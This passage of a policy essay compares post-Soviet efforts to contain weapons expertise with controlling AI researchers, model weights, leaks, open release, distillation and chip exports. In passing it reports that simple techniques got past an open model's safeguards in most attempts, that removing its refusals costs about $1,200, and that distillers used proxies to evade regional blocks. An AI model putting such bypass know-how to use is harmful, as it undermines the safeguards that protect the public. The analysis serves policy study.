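| Need for colleagues and equipment | A team, a laboratory and usually a state | Computers to run it, and people and a laboratory for any physical work |
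| Recall after loss | The authorities can stop a scientist at the border, and some who leave come back | Deleting one copy leaves all the others |

Copying a model's weights is much cheaper than running the model. DeepSeek published R1's 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes at about one byte each and fit on an ordinary external drive. Running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several high-end processors, which most people cannot afford to buy, although they can rent one by the hour. Computing power limits how much work the copies can do, however many a thief makes, and governments can count computing power more easily than files.

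The comparison with Russia is weakest on consent and loyalty. Attachment, conscience and dislike of the customer probably kept many Soviet experts from selling their knowledge. The programs that paid them could work even when badly run, because most of the experts did not want to sell. A weights file has no such motives, so the people guarding it have less room for error.

Even a grant that only delayed a scientist's sale of expertise gave their skills time to fade. But a model file from 2025 will perform the same in 2035, probably on cheaper computers. Newer models will reduce its commercial value without making it less dangerous. Delay can still help if governments use the time to prepare defenses.

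A model also depends less on colleagues than a scientist does. The veteran who kept thinking of other specialists that terrorists would need was listing people from different fields, and one model has some knowledge of all those fields. Users can also run several copies at once on different parts of a problem. This partly replaces a team's range of expertise, but it does not recreate the communal knowledge that a particular team built up by working together, unless its members wrote it down.

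### Whether a model is "embodied expertise"

Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that tacit knowledge is "quite literally, embodied in the people who possess it" and dies with them if they have no successors. Calling a model "embodied expertise" implies that a file can now take the place of those people.

Expertise can partly work apart from the people who hold it. Someone who cannot program can ask a model for a program and get one that works. The documents at Stepnogorsk could not answer questions or suggest what to try after a failed batch, so the staff had to wait for the people who wrote them to come. A model is more useful than a document because it can respond to a description of what went wrong, but it is less useful than a visiting team, whose members can notice a mistake that the user would never have thought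 to describe.

How far a model falls short of human experts depends on the work. It is likely to be strongest where experts have written a lot down and a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It is likely to be weaker where people learned by handling materials or from results they kept secret. Nuclear designers developed their judgment from a limited number of very expensive tests, whose detailed results are classified. Without those results, a developer has little to train a model on and no cheap way to check its answers. Models' rapid progress in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence of progress in weapons design.

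Allison and Herzog wrote in 2025 that models' expertise was often narrow and that models could be less reliable than human researchers. Even so, they thought that in the worst case the most advanced models might rival whole weapons design teams within a few years, partly by making tacit knowledge easier to acquire. They cited Montgomery's more skeptical view that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they often have in the past. They replied that general-purpose AI is different because most states will already have people who use it. That is a good answer about learning to use the software, but it is less convincing about the factories and laboratories, where most of the earlier delays arose.

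The evidence on hands-on skill is recent and thin. In a trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with chatbots from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Four people in the chatbot group and five in the other completed the core tasks, according to *Bio hazards*, a magazine article about the research. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, said that the chatbots often gave plausible but wrong answers. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit, and models have improved since. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, so perhaps they needed to watch someone do the work more than they needed further instructions.

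Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such results by arguing that people who need a model's help cannot tell when the help is bad. If so, the same model is more useful to an experienced scientist than to a novice, because the scientist can spot the errors and already has the manual skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even experts would have to test a model's suggestions in the laboratory. But a weapons program that already employs competent people does such testing anyway, and a model might save it time on other work. Like the single recruit, a model probably adds most to a team that already exists, but unlike the recruit, it can be available to every such team.

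"Embodied expertise" therefore fairly describes some of what a model can do but exaggerates the rest. It is also misleading about whose expertise is in the file. A model has some skill in thousands of fields, more than any one person could learn, but in each it can usually do only part of what a good specialist can. It also lacks much of what its own developers know, such as which training runs failed and how they noticed. Anyone who wants to build a better model, rather than use the existing one, still has reason to hire those developers.

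## The proposal to apply the precedent to AI researchers

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring where AI researchers work and as a sign that incentives could work alongside penalties.

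### Why the treaty covers people as well as chips

The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor any above 10^22. Owners would have to declare, and allow monitoring of, every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

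Limits on chips weaken as algorithms improve, because a model of a given ability then needs less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to keep the same protection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly improvement from threefold to sixtyfold.

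The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. Much of this research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s can supply. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to watch people too.

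Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punished banned work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research, put auditors in high-risk organizations and monitor researchers' employment. *Article IX*, a version of this part of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also provides for monitoring researchers' whereabouts.

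Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC because the treaty could put technical experts out of work. In a companion post, MIRI proposes funded placements in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make the developers more expensive for rogue states to hire. Neither document estimates the cost.

### How many researchers matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that had not published enough detail. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier work. They base this on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

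Broader estimates are far larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the relevant hardware companies. In 2026 Scher considered tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development.

Schweitzer objected that Washington's count of about 500 key Soviet experts included the leaders but left out the specialists they depended on. The same objection can be made to Luan's figure. A government with money and a few good leaders might still need people who can keep thousands of chips working together for months. The estimate of 5,000 is more useful for planning, though it relies on contributor lists from 2025 and earlier.

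### Jobs and surveillance

The ISTC is a poor precedent for monitoring employment. It tracked scientists' work only on projects it paid for and had no records on scientists who never applied. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty more accurately describes the center as giving Soviet nuclear researchers a peaceful alternative to weapons work. Zinberg reported a closer precedent, an American and Russian effort to monitor the whereabouts of several hundred nuclear scientists.

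Monitoring could still be useful even without a good precedent. Barnett points out that there are so few top researchers that a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret program without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because leading physicists in the West had stopped publishing on fission.

The ISTC is a better precedent for the funded placements, but the proposers write much less about these. Scher's 2026 paper catalogs 28 ways to enforce research restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, polygraph tests and sting operations, but does not include jobs for former developers. The paper is mainly about verification, which partly explains the omission, but it also covers several preventive measures.

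The recipients would be very different too. The ISTC's scientists were poor, whereas companies now compete fiercely for AI researchers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A halt would end much of that demand and probably wipe out much of the value of the researchers' stock. But the treaty allows companies to keep running existing models and encourages AI research for particular uses such as drug discovery, so most former developers could probably find well-paid work without help.

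Researchers would therefore seldom break the rules because of hardship. Some might miss frontier work or think the ban was wrong, and Scher lists ideologically motivated academics among the likely violators. A salary alone would do little to change their minds. Avrorin's point that specialists need interesting work as well as an income probably applies even more to people who are already rich. The placements would have to offer research that ambitious people wanted to do.

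Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort in frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort is proportional to the number of people, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would continue. A grant is unlikely to persuade anyone willing to risk prison, so the placements would matter mainly for the undecided. As with the Soviet grants, nobody knows how many people would be in that group.

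The ISTC also needed the host government's written consent for every project. Consent should be easier to get for AI, because most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, and those two governments would run the scheme. But each government would have to trust the other's list of researchers. A state with a secret program could leave its staff off the list, much as Russia kept some of its biological institutes out of the ISTC. Barnett expects that states unwilling to let inspectors into military data centers may also refuse to let them see classified research.

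Countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to its restrictions. MIRI warns that even a few researchers who moved to such a country could give its program a disproportionate boost. It wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to rogue states, and it wants anyone who moves abroad for banned work to risk arrest. These measures resemble Russia's travel bans more than the ISTC's grants.

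### What the placements would cost

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That average covers all staff and leaves out salaries, so total pay for top researchers was probably higher. A placement would not have to match that pay, because a halt would reduce what other employers could offer. The lower figure in the table, $300,000, is an assumed salary without stock.

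| Researchers retained | Annual cost at $300,000 each | Annual cost at $1.5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $150 million | $750 million |
| 5,000 | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

The United States spent about $70 million a year on the Soviet programs, or very roughly $140 million in today's money. The cheapest version of the AI scheme would cost about the same, and the most expensive would cost $7.5 billion, more than 50 times as much. That is still less than 1% of the American defense budget, so governments that believed the danger was serious could afford it. They might find it harder to justify the spending to taxpayers, because the money would go to millionaires to keep them from breaking the law.

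The placements would do little to price a rich state out of the market. If they forced it to pay 100 researchers an extra $300,000 each per year, that would add $30 million a year. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At the treaty's price of about $31,000 per H100, even 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, so a state that could buy the chips could also pay the researchers. The higher pay would be a bigger obstacle for a small group working with few chips.

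### When models do the research

Job placements contain researchers' expertise only while the work still depends on those researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this dependence is weakening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

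If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI assistance contributes about 0.8 of the increase. Without it, the pace would fall to about 1.2, so it accounts for roughly 40% of current progress. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the different causes add up. METR's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main result.

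Anthropic has its own threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the report showed that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A few days before Cotra wrote, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

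*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of tasks that models can complete on their own with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two years. The ISTC took more than two years to open after Baker visited Chelyabinsk-70. With a similar delay now, governments might start paying researchers after models can already do much of their work.

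In the same research, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which idea is worth a large experiment takes the kind of judgment that Luan seemed to have in mind. For a while, automation may therefore make a few hundred people more important and thousands of others less so. That would favor generous placements for 500 researchers over modest ones for 5,000, although training may eventually give models this judgment too.

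The proposers accept most of this objection. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be "far less effective" if AI could automate the research. Scher says that most AI research currently needs both experts and computing power, but that once models are good enough, "only compute is needed".

They reply that governments should stop AI from advancing before it can automate AI research, which is the treaty's purpose. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring models to score below a set limit on tests of research skill. This reply was stronger in 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR's findings suggest that at least one company's models now contribute substantially to AI research. A halt could still prevent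 further progress, but it would have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Scher also argues that automation would make some of the monitoring easier, because inspectors could check everything a model wrote with fewer legal or moral objections than if they watched a person. But they could do this only on chips they knew about, and a model is easier to copy and hide than a researcher. A rogue program that got a copy of a capable enough model would have much less need to hire anyone. Without one, it would still benefit greatly from hiring experienced people, so keeping them in other work would remain valuable.

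### Consent and civil liberties

The ISTC's participants had applied for their grants and accepted audits as a condition. Russia's travel bans were harsher, but they applied to people who had handled state secrets. Many AI researchers learned their field from published papers and have never held a security clearance. The treaty would let officials track their careers because of what they know, even if they have done nothing wrong and taken no government money.

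Other measures in Scher's catalog go further, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure workplaces where they could not bring their own phones. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher acknowledges that, without good safeguards, governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

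American law would also be an obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment would protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too. If the government classified such research to stop its publication, a court would presume this unconstitutional unless the government showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a paper that made training slightly more efficient, even if a hundred such papers together could undermine the treaty.

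Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They recommend narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This argument is a reason to accept the risk of abuse, and it may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it offers little to a researcher who loses a job or a visa because an official misjudged their work.

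The funded placements could reduce the conflict. A researcher who accepted one could agree by contract to report outside work and submit papers for review. In 1980, the US Supreme Court enforced a similar promise by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing before publication. Like the ISTC, governments would learn only about people who signed up, and would need other ways to find the rest.

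## Whether copies of a model can be controlled

Paying or monitoring AI researchers could delay new models, but it would not contain the models that already exist. An employer that hires 10 of a weapons complex's 10,000 scientists gets only those 10 people's skills, whereas anyone who receives one leaked copy of a model's weights has the whole model.

### The chance of a leak

The risk depends on how many organizations hold a copy of the weights as well as on how careful each one is. If every custodian has the same yearly risk of a leak, then

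*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^(custodians × years)*

Suppose a developer, two cloud companies, a government laboratory and a foreign partner hold copies of a model, and each has a 2% risk of a leak per year. The chance of at least one leak within three years is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. The 2% is illustrative, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Custodians | Yearly risk for each | Chance of a leak within three years |
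|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.34% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 70% |

Going from five custodians to two lowers the risk slightly more than making all five twice as safe.

The formula assumes that a leak at one custodian doesn't change the chance of a leak at another, which is probably wrong. Custodians that run the same flawed software would tend to leak together, which lowers the chance of at least one leak. If all five always leaked together, that chance would be 6%, the same as for one custodian. But thieves who fail at one custodian may try the next, which raises the chance.

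Three years may also be too long a period to consider, because a leak does the most damage while nobody else offers an equivalent model. The best open-weight model has the cyber ability that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Over six months, the five custodians' chance of a leak is only about 5%. If the gap stays that short, the public is more likely to get a dangerous ability from another developer's deliberate release than from a theft.

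### Why payment cannot recover a file

An ISTC grant was meant to keep a scientist from agreeing to sell weapons expertise, but someone who has copied a model's weights can use them without anyone's agreement. A government could pay a thief to delete the file, but it could not check that the thief had kept no copy, and the payment would not affect copies that other people held. Paying would also give others a reason to get the file and ask for money.

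Payment can still work before copies spread. A custodian can pay its security staff well and reward outsiders who report flaws. A government could even pay a developer not to publish a model. This is the closest equivalent to the grants to Soviet scientists, because the developer has yet to decide whether to publish. But the government would have to make the same deal with every developer that reached a similar level of capability, and again with each new generation of models.

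These developers may not lack money, either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open-weight models with the House's select committee on China, reported that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. If so, they are not publishing models for income that a foreign government could replace.

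### The case for guarding the weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known argument for keeping dangerous models closed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. They compare publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction to publishing a bioweapons "cookbook", which people could exploit indefinitely.

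Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about public release of a model's weights than about theft by a rival superpower, which would probably keep the weights to itself. They argue that governments can deter one another but have to limit what terrorists can do, because terrorists are harder to deter. They want security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak weights out of conviction.

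They call security against a superpower "implausible" and think attempting it would backfire. By their account, a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Removing them would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site, like the designers in the Soviet closed cities. Not aiming for that level of security is sensible, but a superpower that stole a model might guard it badly or publish it, so it would count as one more custodian in the leak formula.

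Hosted access has another advantage, regardless of how dangerous current models are. A developer that turns out to have been too cautious can publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. That is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, provided that the benefits lost by waiting are not too great.

Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Soviet precedent, but they focus on the control of materials. They credit the Nunn-Lugar program with helping to contain unsecured enriched uranium and chemical weapons after 1991. They argue that the United States should want China to keep track of its AI chips, just as it wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium.

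The plan depends on every developer with a dangerous model guarding it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect governments to see a common interest in this, since none of them gains from better-equipped terrorists. But a government can share that interest and still think a particular model is safe to publish, or that the commercial benefits are worth the risk.

### The case for open release

The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the question in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which it wrote for President Biden after receiving 332 public comments. The report found that open weights let people with few resources take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and let hospitals and banks use a model without sending their data to another company.

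NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to keep monitoring open models and, in particular, to measure how long they take to match the best closed ones.

NTIA acknowledged the drawbacks, including that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access". The French company Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The agency also warned that evidence of danger might emerge only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

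That is a serious problem for a policy of watching and waiting, but a smaller one if new abilities appear in closed models first, because the government then has some months' notice before an open model has them. The notice is of little use, though, if the open model's developer is in another country. An American agency could have restricted Meta or Google in 2024, but it has no authority over a company in Beijing.

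The US government still supports open release. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models and argued that they would have geostrategic value if the rest of the world adopted American ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wants the United States to develop more open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). He has a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes chips and people who run their own models need them. The same article quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Better security at AI companies would not address her concern that a few of them would hold the only copies.

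The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders gain more than attackers when a new ability becomes widely available. He reasons that there are far more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their own software before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organization, so AI adds less to what the team can do.

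Saxe also thinks that limiting the best hosted models would mostly affect defenders. Attackers avoid hosted models, where the developer might notice them, and use open ones that are only a few months behind. Stopping the spread of models altogether would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or the climate.

Saxe thinks the bigger danger is that American companies leave the market for open models to China. If most of the AI in democratic countries were Chinese, Chinese developers' models would run commands on the computers those countries depend on. Saxe concedes that stronger American open models would help some attackers, but considers this a much smaller risk. The House Homeland Security Committee takes a far more negative view of Chinese open-weight models, yet its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. It found that American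 companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best.

Saxe's claim about attackers is strongest for professional teams. It applies less to people who could not have broken into anything before, and they may gain the most from a capable model. He wrote in July 2026 that the predicted crisis should already have arrived if it was coming, but the release that tested his argument came a month later.

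### When an open model caught up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In August the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

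Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on one test and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the protected Claude models.

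Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with Zhipu, so it benefits from the conclusion that open models are dangerous. A US government testing center had independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That supports the general finding but not the close comparison with Mythos Preview.

The head start therefore lasted four or five months. It was useful, but defenders still had to fix the flaws they had found, and users still had to install the fixes. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments for Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 used published fixes to attack a common web browser before its users had received the update. So a flaw remains dangerous until users have updated, even if a defender found it early.

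Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI and defends open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert thought attacks would have become more frequent but not different in kind. A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the field called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by the claim but admitted being nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the software industry works.

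A rise in disclosures is hard to interpret because it can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, but it may also mean that attackers found the flaws first. Actual attacks are better evidence. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

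This looks more like Lambert's acceleration than like a disaster. It also counts against Saxe's view that attackers would gain little, because when attacks are cheaper, attackers can target victims who were not worth the trouble before. The rise began soon after the release of GLM-5.3, which suggests that open weights contributed, but the agency also mentioned resold access, so open weights cannot explain all of it.

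In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, and calls the case an early warning. To judge how much the model contributed, investigators would have to know whether the attackers could have done the same with ordinary tools.

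### The dispute over distillation

Customers can distill even a perfectly guarded model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

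According to the agencies, the companies used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and when a supplier blocked one route, their software switched to another. This resembles the resale of access that the British agency described. Criminals may be able to reach American models through such a market as easily as Chinese laboratories can.

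Chinese officials reject the accusation. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). An American official quoted in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) said that earlier, at private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to the official, they said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

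The narrower argument is reasonable. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful. They object to evading blocks and breaching the suppliers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but breaking a contract is less serious than theft, since the developer sold the answers to the customer. American developers are also in an awkward position because they trained their own models on text whose authors mostly received nothing.

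How much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation is also disputed. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe it as the core of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory is not entirely convincing about DeepSeek. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek had published the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates, but the original R1, whose apparently low cost caused alarm, cannot have been trained using either model.

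Distillation would be hard to stop even if both governments wanted to. Reuters found one project, among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, in which university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. Fifty accounts asking 100 questions each could collect 5,000 answers without looking unusual. A supplier that watches for heavy use could catch a large campaign but would probably miss a small, well-chosen one.

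The NSA, CISA and the FBI also recommend that suppliers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. But if a supplier wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if they are writing medical software.

Reuters notes, however, that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Chinese researchers also warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation is therefore more like a Russian professor teaching foreign students in Russia than like a professor emigrating.

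### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

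The exemption is realistic, because no license can recall a file people have already downloaded. The rule on hosted access has a weakness American companies know well, which is that a foreign customer could distill a Chinese model through its programming interface without anyone exporting the model.

How the draft treats new open-source releases could matter more. Saxe's argument that copies will spread anyway rests largely on Chinese developers continuing to publish strong models. If officials in Beijing can license a release, they can presumably also refuse one. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and notes that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If China stopped publishing its best models, open models would fall further behind closed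 ones, and each month of guarded access would give more time. The commerce ministry said that the draft aims partly to prevent misuse, but that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

### What developers and governments can still control

A developer has the most control over a model when deciding what to teach it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once the weights are public. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because copies of the model also lack that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text on dangerous biology. Their models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the information when a user included it with the question.

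Filtering suits subjects that most users never need. It would not work well for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A developer that removed this skill would have a model that was worse at programming, and few developers would accept that while their competitors kept the skill in their models.

In staged access, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more later. NTIA described this in 2024 as a way to let risks appear before access widens. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026. It released Mythos as a restricted preview in April, then in June publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November it offered a newer model under two names. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations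 working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

This lets defenders use an ability the public lacks, and Anthropic can change the terms at any time. But something leaks at every stage. Three months after Claude Fable 5 came out, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from it to train its Kimi K3 model. Selected organizations can also misjudge their staff or lose their passwords. The arrangement also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of concentration of power that worries Seger.

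Once a model's weights are public, its use is still limited by the computing power needed to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licenses that record where each advanced chip goes, and chips that report their location and need regular authorization to keep working. Tracking chips is more practical than tracking files because very few companies make the chips. They expect these measures to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, though they do not claim the measures would be perfectly secure.

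Their main evidence is that a model's test scores track the computing power used to train it very closely. But someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it. Ament and colleagues spent only about $1,000 on computing to have GLM-5.3 carry out its attack. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, that buys 400 chip-hours, or about two days on an ordinary eight-chip server. MIRI's treaty would not cover a cluster that small. A renter in an approved country would also pass the location check, unless the rental company checked who the customer was and how the chips were being used.

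Computing power still limits how many attacks someone can run. Running 10,000 such attacks at that price would cost $10 million, and a rental company would be more likely to notice. Controls on chips are therefore more useful against large campaigns than against a single intrusion. They also become less effective each year, as the treaty's chip limit would.

Controls on materials and equipment do not depend on how many copies of a model exist. A group with a copy of the best model would still have to make or steal enriched uranium. For biology, Hendrycks and colleagues point to suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and refuse those for known pathogens. Screening protects only against people who need to order from a participating supplier, and living material is harder to track than uranium because it reproduces. Even so, these measures would work against someone with a stolen model,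 a downloaded one or no model at all.

Cyberattacks need no special materials, which may be why the effects of spreading copies have appeared there first. Attackers still need a vulnerable target, and the British agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Governments could therefore reduce the damage by paying hospitals, banks and small companies to replace old software and install updates. Unlike a payment to someone who holds the weights, that money would protect against every copy at once.
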